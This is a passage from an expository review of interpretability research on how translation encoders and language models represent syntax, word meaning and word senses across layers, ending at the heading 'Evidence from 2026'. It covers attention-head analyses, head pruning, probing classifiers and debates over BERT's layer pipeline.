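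Raganato and Tiedemann did this for all 48 heads in each of their seven encoders, on 1,000 English sentences with hand-checked trees. The table gives each encoder's best head, scored by the percentage of words attached to the correct word.

| Target language | Best head | Layer of that head |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 36.0 | 6 |
| German | 35.9 | 2 |
| Estonian | 35.1 | 2 |
| Finnish | 35.3 | 2 |
| Russian | 36.1 | 3 |
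| Turkish | 31.8 | 1 |
| Chinese | 38.9 | 4 |

Random weights scored 10.1, a right-branching tree, which chains neighbouring words together, scored 35.08, and a supervised parser scored 88.22. Raganato and Tiedemann take the encoders' higher scores than random weights as a sign that the encoders learn some syntactic relations, although only the Chinese encoder's best head scored clearly above the right-branching tree.

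Chaining neighbours works because many English dependencies are short. In the running example, attaching each word to the next one is correct for "Obama", "the" and "of", three of the seven links. A head that always attends to the next word will get a similar score without any grammar, and the researchers saw this pattern in the higher-scoring trees they inspected.

The procedure also made high scores easier to get, because the researchers supplied the correct root, which attention weights do not reveal, and chose the best head from 48. However, the test requires a single head to capture every type of relation, so a head that tracked only objects could do so very accurately and still get a low score. The best heads come from every layer except the fifth, so they are not evidence that syntax is located in a particular layer.

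### Phrases from all heads together

Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, looked for phrases instead of dependencies, and combined the attention heads instead of choosing one. They inspected Transformer encoders with six layers of 16 heads, trained on about 486,000 sentences. In roughly two thirds of the heads, they found runs of neighbouring tokens that all attended to the same token, and these runs often resembled phrases. For example, if "the", "capital", "of" and "USA" all gave their largest weight to one token, those four words would be a candidate phrase.

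The method weights each candidate by the average attention in its run, adds up the weights over all heads, and rescales them so that short phrases do not dominate. It then searches for the best way to split the sentence into two parts, each part into two more, and so on. If s is the score of a stretch of tokens and w is its weight as a candidate phrase, the method first averages the two:

v(a, b) = [s(a, b) + w(a, b)] / 2

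Single tokens have a score of 1. The score of a longer stretch, from token a to token b, is the average value of its two parts at the best place k to split it:

s(a, b) = maxₖ [v(a, k) + v(k+1, b)] / 2

No step uses grammatical labels. Mareček and Rosa compared the resulting trees with those from an automatic parser, using an F1 score based on whether phrases in the two trees cross.

| Source language | Best balanced tree | Untrained encoder | Trained encoders |
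|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.8 | 22.3 | 32.6 and 32.8 |
| German | 34.8 | 29.3 | 42.6 and 43.6 |
| French | 31.3 | 25.3 | 41.9 and 44.2 |

The trained encoders beat the best baseline by 6 to 13 points. This is better evidence than the dependency trees provide, partly because nobody selected the heads. But the baselines were balanced trees, which split a sentence into roughly equal halves. Mareček and Rosa note that the parser's English trees are strongly right-branching, so a right-branching baseline would have been a harder test for English, as it was for Raganato and Tiedemann.

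The method finds small phrases more reliably than large ones. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) reports that an earlier version often detected noun phrases and short verb phrases but did not often detect larger units. In one tree from the later paper, "their plants" and "have been damaged" were joined only at the top, although the first is the subject of the second. The encoder may represent only the parts of a tree that help with translation, or represent syntax in a form that does not match these trees.

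Mareček and Rosa also chose the heads that gave the best trees on the first 100 test sentences. This raised F1 by 3 to 10 points, but they warn that the selection may have inflated the scores. On average, 36% of the chosen heads came from the first layer, 23% from the next three layers together, and 40% from the top two. If syntax had its own layers in the middle, one would expect more of the chosen heads to come from there.

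Attention weights can also be misleading. Above the first layer, the vector at "capital" already contains information from other words, so a head that attends to "capital" may be retrieving that information instead. A head's output may also have little or no effect on the layer's output.

### Heads with particular roles

Searching for one relation at a time gives clearer results. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) examined networks that translated from English into Russian, German and French, each with a six-layer encoder containing 48 attention heads. They first estimated how much each head contributed to the network's predictions by tracing the predicted word's score backwards and dividing it among the parts that produced it. In each layer, a few heads contributed much more than the rest, and these tended to have one of three roles.

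Positional heads give their largest attention weight to the same relative position, in practice the previous or next token, at least 90% of the time. They were among the most important heads, and their largest weight was above 0.8 on average.

Syntactic heads link words in a particular dependency relation. A head counted as syntactic only if it was at least 10% more accurate than a rule that always picks the most common relative position for that relation. A head that only attends to its neighbour cannot beat this baseline, so the test avoids the problem that affected the extracted trees. The table gives the most accurate head for each relation in the English-Russian encoders, followed by the baseline. An automatic parser supplied the correct links.

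| Attention from and to | WMT data: head / baseline | Film subtitles: head / baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Subject to verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| Verb to object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object to verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Noun to adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adjective to noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Verb to adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| Adverb to verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

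The gains are large for objects and subjects but small for most modifiers. In English, an adjective usually comes right before its noun, so position alone is already enough to identify the noun in most cases. For "receives" in the running example, the best object head would probably give its largest weight to "Netanyahu".

Subject heads were more accurate in the network trained on subtitles. Voita and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that this is because subtitles have more variety in grammatical person. About 53% of subjects in the subtitles are in the first or second person, compared with 9% in the WMT data, and a Russian verb often has to agree with its subject in person.

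A single head in the first layer played the third role, attending to the rarest words in the sentence. In the subtitle network, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences tested, excluding those made up entirely of very common tokens. It was by far the most important head in the first layer of every network. However, it may be a sign of overfitting, like the extreme influence of rare tokens that Voita, Sennrich and Titov found in the same layer.

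### Removing heads

To find out whether the other heads matter, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each encoder head by a gate gᵢ and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ Σᵢ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

A larger λ closes more gates. Each head's gate has the same value for every sentence, and each ended up almost completely open or closed. The decoder's weights stayed fixed, so it could not compensate for the removed heads.

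In the English-Russian network trained on WMT data, ten of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full network. For subtitles, four were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. With only four heads, at least two of the six encoder layers have no attention, so no information passes between words in those layers. The network can therefore translate subtitles, which averaged eight tokens per sentence, without gathering context in every encoder layer.

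Heads with a recognisable role were the last to disappear. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle network, they still covered all the identified roles. With fewer heads, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads also began to track syntactic relations.

This is stronger evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, but the encoder's remaining weights kept training while the gates closed. The experiment therefore shows which heads are enough after the encoder has adapted, but does not prove that the original network did not use the others. BLEU scores may also not reflect errors in rare constructions.

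Networks with few attention heads did worse when trained from scratch than when pruned from a full network. When the researchers pruned every kind of attention in the WMT network, leaving five heads in the encoder and 21 in the decoder, its score fell from 29.6 to 28.90 BLEU. A network trained from scratch with the same few heads scored 28.41. Extra heads seem to help a network learn, even if it can later work without them.

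Newer theoretical work suggests how attention heads can be both specialised and redundant. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) concludes that dividing a fixed number of key entries among several heads reduces interference between the relations they track, but that heads with too few entries cannot represent a relation properly. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified model of attention with a known number of hidden features, and reports that pruning can remove all but about one head per feature without much loss. In the translation encoders, by contrast, a head that survived pruning sometimes handled several relations at once.

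## Word meaning and semantic relations

Researchers have tested the popular claim that the highest layers represent meaning by using three properties they can label: the semantic class of a word, the semantic relation between two words, and the sense of an ambiguous word. None of these is the meaning of a whole sentence. For example, the two men have the same roles in "Obama receives Netanyahu" and "Obama never receives Netanyahu", even though the second sentence denies the first.

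### What the labels distinguish

Semantic tags separate uses of a word that share a part of speech. In comparing semantic tags with parts of speech, Belinkov and colleagues give the example of "herself" in "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book". The word is a pronoun in both, but it is reflexive in the first sentence and adds emphasis in the second. Spanish uses "se" for the first and "misma" for the second, so a translation network has to distinguish the two uses.

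The tags also distinguish the determiners "every", "no" and "some", and a comma has a different tag depending on whether it joins items or introduces an apposition. Nouns for roles ("boxer") have a different tag from nouns for concepts ("wheel"), since one thing can have several roles but cannot be two different concepts.

The English data have 87 labels for semantic relations, such as originator and location, and the Czech data have 64. Word senses are the different meanings of one word, such as the two meanings of "capital".

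### Semantic tags by layer

For this comparison, Belinkov and colleagues trained four-layer LSTM encoders on two million sentence pairs from United Nations documents. The encoders read English from left to right. The table shows how accurately a probe with one hidden layer predicted semantic tags. The majority baseline scores 82.0%, and a network of the same type as the encoders trained directly on the tags scores 91.4%.

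| Target language | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 81.9 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Spanish | 81.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| French | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 81.8 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 88.1 |
| Chinese | 81.8 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| English (autoencoder) | 81.2 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.1 |

The first layer brings nearly all the improvement. In the English-Spanish encoder, accuracy rises by 5.8 points from the embeddings to layer 1 and by only 0.9 points from layer 1 to layer 4. The other translation encoders gain even less above layer 1, and all five get worse at layer 2 before they recover. The difference between layers 1 and 4 is statistically significant for every target language except Chinese, but the test set has over 265,000 words, so even a difference of 0.2 points is significant.

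From these results, Belinkov and colleagues conclude that the higher layers capture semantics better and that the lower ones are usually better for part-of-speech tagging. The difference in these networks is small. From layer 1 to layer 4, average accuracy rose by 0.4 points for semantic tags and fell by 0.1 points for parts of speech. For Spanish and French, accuracy rose on both tasks.

The top layer's advantage may be somewhat larger than measured. A word's identity alone predicts its semantic tag 82% of the time, and in ELMo a probe could recover word identity more easily from the lower layer. If the same is true here, layer 1's score partly reflects word identity rather than meaning in context.

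A layer's depth may also matter less than whether the decoder reads from it. Averaged over target languages, the second layer scored 88.7% in a two-layer encoder, where it was the top layer, and 87.4% in a four-layer encoder. Making the encoder deeper did not help, as the top layers of encoders with two, three and four layers scored 88.7%, 88.4% and 88.2%. Reading in both directions raised the four-layer encoder's score much more, from 87.8% to 91.3% at the first layer and from 88.2% to 91.9% at the fourth.

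The autoencoder copied sentences almost perfectly (96.6 BLEU), but by its top layer the probe did no better than the most-frequent-tag baseline. Accuracy on dependency labels, however, rose with depth.

### Which tags gain from the higher layers

Layer 4 improved most over layer 1 on tags for discourse links, which mark subordinate clauses, coordinated clauses and appositions. Layer 4 was also better for distinguishing roles from concepts and for tagging events and tense, quantifiers and other logical words, and comparisons.

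Modality was an exception, with better results at layer 1. This category contains a small set of mostly unambiguous words, such as "must", "may" and "not", which a probe can memorise. Results for names did not improve significantly either, although telling a person from a place seems clearly to depend on meaning. Belinkov and colleagues note that many names were missing from the networks' vocabulary.

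In one test sentence, a battle "erupted after gunmen fired on U.S. troops". The probe on layer 1 gave "after" a tag usually used for prepositions, as in "after the war". The probe on layer 4 correctly tagged it as introducing a subordinate clause.

Belinkov and colleagues attribute such improvements to the larger context in higher layers. But these encoders process sentences from left to right, so no layer's vector for "after" can reflect the later words "gunmen fired". Layer 4 may make better use of the words before "after", or its probe may simply predict links between clauses more often. In "lame gait and wrinkled skin", the probe on layer 4 tagged "and" as a link between clauses, though it joins two noun phrases. The annotation probably contains the same mistake, so this counted as a success for layer 4. In two other sentences, the probe on layer 4 correctly tagged a word that the annotation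 had wrong.

The discourse tags are also close to syntax. The three tags mark much the same constructions as dependent clauses, words joined by "and", and appositions, which were among the dependency relations that benefited most from higher layers. The largest gain in "semantics" may therefore partly reflect the same gain in syntax.

### Semantic relations

Belinkov and colleagues, in their longer article on morphology, syntax and semantics, used the same kind of word-pair probe to predict semantic relations as they used for dependency labels. The probe scored 81.5% for English and 87.8% for Czech in their results table, compared with 57.3% and 63.1% for the majority baseline. The accompanying text gives about 80% and 85% instead, and it gives 91.4% for semantic tags where the table has 93.4%. The published journal version still contains both sets of figures. Depending on which figures are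 right, the probes removed between 46% and 67% of the baseline's errors on these three tasks.

The best single layer was the fourth in the Czech-English and English-German encoders and the third in the English-Czech encoder. The table shows the five relations that gained most from higher layers and the five that gained least, with gains averaged over networks translating from English. The average distance across all relations was 3.34 words.

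| Relation | Example | Average distance in words | Gain from higher layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accompaniment | He works without his glasses | 6.93 | Among the largest |
| Location | a match in a foreign country | 4.77 | Among the largest |
| Direction | He made a step from the wall | 4.41 | Among the largest |
| Beneficiary | He did it for their sake | 4.40 | Among the largest |
| Addressee | He gave the child a toy | 3.69 | Among the largest |
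| Link to earlier text | Hence, I'm happy | 7.73 | Among the smallest |
| Difference | four days later | 2.54 | Among the smallest |
| Alternative | "or" and a word in a list | 2.22 | Among the smallest |
| Negation | did not want | 2.17 | Among the smallest |
| Extent | "almost" and a quantity | 1.87 | Among the smallest |

Higher layers mostly help with loose relations between distant words, as they did in syntax. The link between "receives" and "capital" in the running example is a location, which is one of the types that benefit. Links to earlier text are the exception to this pattern, probably because words like "hence" and "however" nearly always have this role and are easy to memorise. Distance also does not explain all of the gains, since some of the most distant relations are not among those that improved most. Accuracy for difference, alternative and extent fell in some of the higher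 layers.

These labels also overlap with syntactic ones, so a probe that can detect the grammatical relation can often predict the semantic one from it. Passive sentences would be a better test because the two relations differ more in them.

Training on several languages improved the representation of these relations in most cases. An English-Czech network scored 78.8% on English relations, while a network of the same size that translated English into four languages scored 81.2%. The multilingual network's Czech translations were slightly worse, at 21.8 BLEU compared with 22.3. It had four times as much training data, so the extra languages may not be the only reason for the improvement.

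Context seems to help less with some tasks that depend more on meaning. In a 2019 study cited by Belinkov and colleagues, Tenney and colleagues compared a translation encoder with several language models. Vectors with context outperformed vectors of isolated words by a large margin on syntactic tasks, but by a smaller margin on identifying fine-grained semantic attributes and working out what a pronoun refers to.

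### Tags and names in Transformer encoders

Raganato and Tiedemann also tested their Transformer encoders on semantic tags and on the names of people, places and organisations. As with parts of speech, some outputs had the wrong number of labels, which complicates the results. The table shows how accuracy on semantic tags and the share of such outputs changed from the first layer to the sixth.

| Target language | Tags, layer 1 | Tags, layer 6 | Change in length errors (points) | Best layer for tags | Best layer for names |
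|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 83.99 | 86.27 | −1.88 | 6 | 3 |
| German | 84.05 | 85.71 | −2.57 | 5 | 4 |
| Estonian | 81.87 | 82.27 | −0.18 | 5 | 4 |
| Finnish | 81.99 | 82.96 | −0.85 | 5 | 4 |
| Russian | 83.36 | 84.56 | −2.28 | 4 | 3 |
| Turkish | 79.04 | 78.67 | +1.91 | 4 | 5 |
| Chinese | 84.08 | 85.98 | −3.01 | 6 | 3 |

Semantic tags were easiest to predict from the fourth to sixth layers, while parts of speech were usually easiest to predict from the first three. This fits the popular claim better than the LSTM results do. But tagging accuracy rose by more than a point only in the four encoders where length errors fell most, and it fell in the Turkish encoder, where length errors rose. Some of the improvement may therefore come from producing the right number of tags.

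Probe performance on names usually peaked in the third or fourth layer, close to where it peaked for phrase boundaries. Telling whether a name refers to a person or a place depends on meaning, but the probe also has to find where the name begins and ends, which is more like finding phrases.

### Choosing a word sense

Ambiguous words provide a more direct test of meaning in context, because the form stays the same while the correct translation changes. The German word "Bank", for example, can mean a bank or a bench. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, studied German nouns with an average of 2.3 to 2.4 senses. They gave a classifier the noun's vector and the embedding of a possible translation, and had it predict whether the translation fitted the sentence.

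| Vector for the noun | Recurrent, to English | Transformer, to English | Recurrent, to French | Transformer, to French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 63.1 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| Top encoder layer | 94.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 95.6 |
| Top decoder layer | 97.9 | 91.2 | 95.1 | 91.6 |

A noun's embedding is the same in every sentence, so a classifier using it can at best learn the most frequent sense. The encoder's vectors did much better. Most of the improvement came at the first layer, as with semantic tags, but accuracy kept rising with depth. The recurrent encoder's figures in the table use only the right-to-left pass. With both directions it reached 96.8% for English and 95.7% for French, about as accurate as the Transformer, though with vectors twice as long.

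The decoder's vectors come from just before it outputs the noun's translation. They were better than the encoder's vectors in the recurrent network but worse in the Transformer. Tang and colleagues suggest that a decoder vector contains other information needed to choose the next word, which may interfere with the classification.

The measured gap between the embeddings and the encoder may be exaggerated. For translation into English, the researchers built 50,792 examples from 7,359 sentences, about seven per sentence, and picked the test examples at random. Many noun vectors in the test set must therefore also occur in the training set, paired with other translations. The classifier may have recognised some of these vectors, which it could not do with embeddings, since a word's embedding is the same in every sentence. An untrained encoder would be a useful control.

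Marvin and Koehn reported in 2018 that higher layers were no better than lower ones at separating word senses. Tang and colleagues point out that the earlier study had 426 examples, compared with about 40,000 in theirs, and that it took its layers from networks of different depths. The second difference may matter more, because in semantic tagging the top layer of a network does better than the first, but the top layer of a deeper network does no better than that of a shallower one.

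Attention weights give some idea of how a Transformer encoder separates senses. In the first layer, 87% to 90% of the ambiguous nouns gave their largest weight to themselves. From the second layer on, much more of the weight went to other words. Ambiguous nouns gave less weight to themselves than nouns in general did, and the researchers also measured how widely each noun spread its attention:

E = −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ

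Here wⱼ is the noun's attention weight on token j, averaged over the heads. E is zero if all the weight is on one token and highest if every token gets the same weight. From the second layer on, ambiguous nouns had lower E than other nouns, so their attention was concentrated on fewer words. This need not conflict with the large improvement at the first layer, because a noun's context can contribute a lot even when its largest weight is on itself.

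The results of sense tests also depend on the languages involved. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026), a study of lexical ambiguity in language models, notes that languages may divide senses differently and that translation does not always preserve a distinction. If English uses one word for two senses of a German noun, a German-English network can translate the noun without separating them. A low score on that distinction would then show only that the translation did not require it.

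### Ambiguous words in language models

A network can still mistranslate a word when a classifier can identify the word's sense from its vector. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which conventional translation networks failed on 40% to 50% of sentences with highly ambiguous words. The classifiers scored far better, but they were tested on different sentences and only had to accept or reject one proposed translation. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which very large language models matched or beat the best translation systems on such sentences.

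*DiBiMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for ambiguous words in translation, reports that more recent systems still struggle with these words, especially in their less frequent meanings. It also reports that standard translation evaluation is ineffective at measuring this ability. Words that look alike in two languages also cause errors. The German "Angel", for example, means a fishing rod, but language models tend to give such words their meaning in the language with more training data.

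The clearest layer-by-layer results come from tests without translation. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the vectors of words such as "bank" and "mouse" in pairs of sentences, using cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity). They also copied the word's vector from one sentence into the other, a technique called activation patching, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those predicted for the first sentence. The table gives results for words with unrelated meanings.

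| Model and measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), median distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), matching tokens | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B), median distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B), matching tokens | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The vectors differed most in the middle layers and then became more similar, while the predictions for the next token kept moving apart. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers still contain the distinction in a form that cosine distance does not fully capture. This is plausible, but near the top of a language model a copied vector has few layers left to pass through before the prediction, so a high match there is almost inevitable and less informative than the results from the middle layers.

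It is also unclear how much of the distance comes from the word's sense. In one of the sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", a decoder-only model computes its vector for "bank" without any information from the later word "river". As a control, the researchers compared words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances were much smaller, so position alone cannot explain the result. Different preceding words could still explain it, and comparing the same sense in unrelated sentences would help to rule that out.

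In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) changed word translations by inserting vectors into a small language model, EuroLLM. The model had translated the French noun "avocat" into English as "avocado" instead of the expected "attorney". The researchers averaged the model's vectors for the concept "attorney" from prompts in other languages and inserted them into a French-English prompt for a different word. The model then wrote "attorney". The same method changed the translation of the Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow", and the French "tour", which the model had copied unchanged, became "tower".

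The vectors at the source word therefore affect which sense appears in the translation. But the prompts contained isolated words, so the model had no context for choosing a sense. Much of the effect came from averaging over languages, because an ambiguity that exists only in French disappears when the vectors come from languages with separate words for the two meanings. Körner and colleagues therefore describe some of the apparent improvements as changes in which sense the model selects, not as better translation ability.

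## Whether the levels of language appear in a fixed order

The popular claim is that word forms, syntax and meaning appear in that order, so testing it means comparing all three in the same network. Researchers usually do this by calculating an average position among the layers for each kind of label. Different ways of calculating this average do not always give the same order.

### The classical sequence in BERT

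The best-known evidence for a fixed order comes from BERT, a bidirectional masked language model for English that Google released in 2018. Its base version has 12 Transformer layers and its large version has 24. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) compared these layers with the classical pipeline of language processing, a chain of separate programs. The first tags parts of speech, and later ones parse the sentence, recognise names, label semantic roles and resolve coreference (find the words that refer to the same person or thing).

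The researchers froze BERT and trained probes for eight tasks, including these five. For their first measure, the probe draws on all layers at once, through a weighted sum of a token's vectors:

h = γ Σₗ sₗ hₗ

Here hₗ is the token's vector at layer l, layer 0 is the embedding, and γ scales the sum. The weights sₗ are positive and add up to one, and the probe learns them along with its other parameters. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

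centre of gravity = Σₗ l · sₗ

For the second measure, they trained a series of probes. The first could use only the embeddings, the next could also use layer 1, and so on up to the top. If F(l) is the score with layers 0 to l, the gain from adding layer l is

Δₗ = F(l) − F(l − 1)

and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σₗ l · Δₗ / Σₗ Δₗ

Suppose a network has three layers, and a probe scores 70 with the embeddings alone, 85 with layer 1 added, 90 with layer 2 and 90 with layer 3. The gains are 15, 5 and 0, so the expected layer is (15 + 10 + 0) / 20 = 1.25. If the probe that uses all the layers gives layers 0 to 3 the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the centre of gravity is 1.9. The expected layer depends on how early the probe can solve the examples, while the centre of gravity depends on which layers it gives the most weight.

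Tenney and colleagues report the same order with both measures. Parts of speech come first, followed by phrases, dependency relations, semantic roles and coreference. The order was broadly the same in both versions of BERT, and each task appeared at about the same depth relative to the total number of layers.

In the 24-layer version, however, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to the probe's ability to guess many labels from shallow statistics. For example, it got 89% of part-of-speech tags right at layer 0. The semantic tasks were also harder to locate than the syntactic ones. Two of them were classifying the relation between two nouns and identifying properties of the participants in an event. For both, the weights were nearly equal across layers, and the gains came gradually through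 almost all the layers.

The order also fails in individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. After identifying it as the one being "smoked", they relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. The semantic role came before the correct name type, the reverse of their order in the pipeline. This sequence of predictions does not prove that BERT used the role to correct the type.

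### How well the measurements fit a pipeline

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tested the claim statistically on the published results for the eight tasks. The expected layer correlated very strongly with the order of the pipeline (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.319). With only eight tasks, the weak correlation could easily be chance (p = 0.44).

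The strong correlation could also arise because gains on tasks later in the pipeline are spread more evenly over the layers (r = −0.869 between pipeline position and unevenness). An even distribution over 24 layers gives an expected layer of 12.5, even though no layer matters more than any other. A task can therefore have a high expected layer because its gains are spread out, even if no late stage handles it. The largest gain came within the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight.

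An even spread across layers may also explain why the centre of gravity gives a different order. If a semantic task has nearly equal weights over layers 0 to 24, its centre of gravity is about 12, which can be lower than that of a syntactic task whose weights are concentrated in the upper half.

Niu and colleagues also re-examined the results of Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, whose 2019 study found surface information at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The study used two surface tasks (such as predicting sentence length), three syntactic tasks and five semantic ones. Niu and colleagues compared the claimed order with the order of each task's best layer using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across all ten tasks, the two orders matched moderately well (τ = 0.596). Without the surface tasks, τ fell to 0.269.

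They then built a new probe, GridLoc, which learns separate weights for layers and token positions in each sentence. They trained it with 20 random seeds and recorded its weights after each of 30 rounds of training. The result was similar, with τ = 0.503 for all tasks and 0.134 for syntax against semantics. The layer with the highest weight varied between sentences and between seeds. In a task about syntactic tree depth, it also varied by part of speech, averaging layer 3.2 for prepositions and 7.3 for nouns.

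Part of this result depends on what counts as semantic. Three of the five semantic tasks test the tense of the main verb and the number of the subject and object, which one of the paper's reviewers considered closer to grammar. If these three count as syntax, there are six syntactic tasks, which peak between layers 6 and 9 in the original study, and the two remaining semantic tasks peak at layers 9 and 12. The results then mostly fit the claimed order, but only two tasks represent semantics, and differences between layers can be tiny. For tense, layers 6 and 11 differ by at most 0.3 percentage points.

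The measurements therefore support Niu and colleagues on the main point. Surface information is reliably easier to extract from lower layers in BERT, but the evidence for a separate syntactic stage followed by a semantic one is weak. Niu and colleagues also doubt that the classical pipeline was always strict. Pioneers of machine translation tried to carry ambiguities between stages, and the rigid sequence became popular only in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

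### How the choice of examples changes the order

Even with the same measure, the order depends on the test sentences. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) repeated the expected-layer measurements on the 12-layer BERT for seven of the eight tasks, leaving out parts of speech. They sorted the examples by context length, the distance between the first and last token that a label concerns. This is the length of the name when the label concerns a name, and the distance between the two words when it concerns a dependency relation.

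For coreference, semantic roles, dependency relations and relations between nouns, the expected layer rose as the researchers included longer examples. Differences in length can therefore reverse the order of two tasks. Dependency relations had a lower expected layer than names within every range of lengths, but they would have a higher one if all the dependency examples spanned nine tokens or more and all the names spanned three to five.

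Giving two tasks the same mix of lengths changed the gap between them by up to 1.24 layers and reversed the order of some pairs. By choosing the mix for each task separately, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks. No choice of lengths can produce the rest, so length does not fully explain the order.

### Why translation studies disagree about syntax

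The same factor helps explain an apparent contradiction between two studies of translation encoders. Raganato and Tiedemann found parts of speech and the boundaries of short phrases mostly in the lower half of the encoder, while Belinkov and colleagues found that dependency relations were easier to predict from higher layers, especially between distant words. Both results concern syntax in a broad sense, but the first study tested small units and the second tested links that can span many words.

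Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, found both patterns in a single English-German encoder with four LSTM layers that read in both directions. For each word, their probes predicted its part of speech and the types of the three smallest phrases around it, called the parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. For "capital" in the running example, these phrases are "the capital", "the capital of USA" and "in the capital of USA", so their labels are noun phrase, noun phrase and prepositional phrase. The table gives the probes' accuracy for this encoder and for a language model that combined two LSTM networks, one for each reading direction.

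| Network and label | Majority baseline | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: part of speech | 88.01 | 92.74 | 91.98 | 91.91 | 91.95 |
| Translation: parent | 81.90 | 89.75 | 90.40 | 90.88 | 90.83 |
| Translation: grandparent | 54.22 | 70.72 | 73.11 | 75.72 | 77.76 |
| Translation: great-grandparent | 45.11 | 56.31 | 59.09 | 63.03 | 67.52 |
| Language model: part of speech | 88.01 | 90.93 | 93.59 | 93.04 | 91.65 |
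| Language model: parent | 81.90 | 87.24 | 92.32 | 91.37 | 90.00 |
| Language model: grandparent | 54.22 | 62.51 | 78.62 | 76.06 | 71.89 |
| Language model: great-grandparent | 45.11 | 47.02 | 64.23 | 63.02 | 59.71 |

In the translation encoder, the probe predicts parts of speech best from layer 1, parent phrases from layer 3, and the two larger phrases from layer 4. Higher layers matter more for larger phrases. From layer 1 to layer 4, accuracy falls by 0.8 points for parts of speech and rises by 1.1, 7.0 and 11.2 points for the three phrase labels, from smallest to largest. For the largest phrase, the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes rises from 20% to 41%. Testing only parts of speech and parent phrases would suggest that syntax is low in the network or that layers differ little, while testing only the two larger phrases would suggest that it is at the top.

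This encoder was an LSTM, so the same explanation may not hold for Raganato and Tiedemann's Transformers, where length errors also lowered the scores in the upper layers.

One result from the same encoder does not fit this pattern. When the probe had to decide whether a dependency linked two words at all, accuracy was 73% at layer 1 and 63% at each of the higher layers. Each unlinked pair was a word and another chosen at random from the same sentence. Linked words are usually closer together than random ones, so a probe could do well by recognising neighbours, which tend to be easier to identify from the first LSTM layer. But the language model's accuracy on the same task peaked at layer 3, at 80%, so closeness is at best part of the explanation.

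### How the training task changes the profile

In the language model, prediction of all four labels peaks at layer 2 and then declines, so the peaks show no order from small phrases to large ones. The gain from layer 1 to layer 2 is still greater for larger phrases, at 17.2 points for great-grandparent labels compared with 2.7 for parts of speech.

Blevins and colleagues suggest that information about the next word replaces syntactic information near the top, and later measurements by Voita, Sennrich and Titov also indicate this. A translation encoder has no next word to predict. The two networks also differed in their training data and settings, so their absolute scores are hard to compare, but this affects the rise and fall of scores within each network less.

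In a more extreme example, the part-of-speech accuracy of a third network, trained to label semantic roles, fell from 90.6% at the first layer to 53.9% at the top, far below the majority baseline of 88.0%. So even basic grammatical information can become hard to extract from a network when its task no longer requires it.

A layer's relative position also depends on what counts as the whole network. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, compared several studies and found that syntax was strongest in the middle layers of Transformer language models but in the top layers of translation encoders. They point out that an encoder is only the first half of a translator. In a network with six encoder layers and six decoder layers, the top of the encoder is layer 6 of 12. Counted this way, syntax is strongest around the middle of both kinds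 of network.

This is a useful correction, but their evidence for translation encoders is weak. It comes from dependency trees extracted from Raganato and Tiedemann's attention weights. Even in the best layer of each encoder, these trees attached only 17.5% to 24.0% of words correctly, fewer than linking each word to its neighbour would. The rising scores for dependency relations and larger phrases in LSTM encoders support the idea better. Comparing depths this way also treats the encoder and decoder as one stack, although the decoder starts with a different sentence.

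The number of layers also matters, because a shallow network has little room for a sequence of levels. Tenney and colleagues found that the first of ELMo's two LSTM layers was more informative than the second for every task.

### Evidence from 2026

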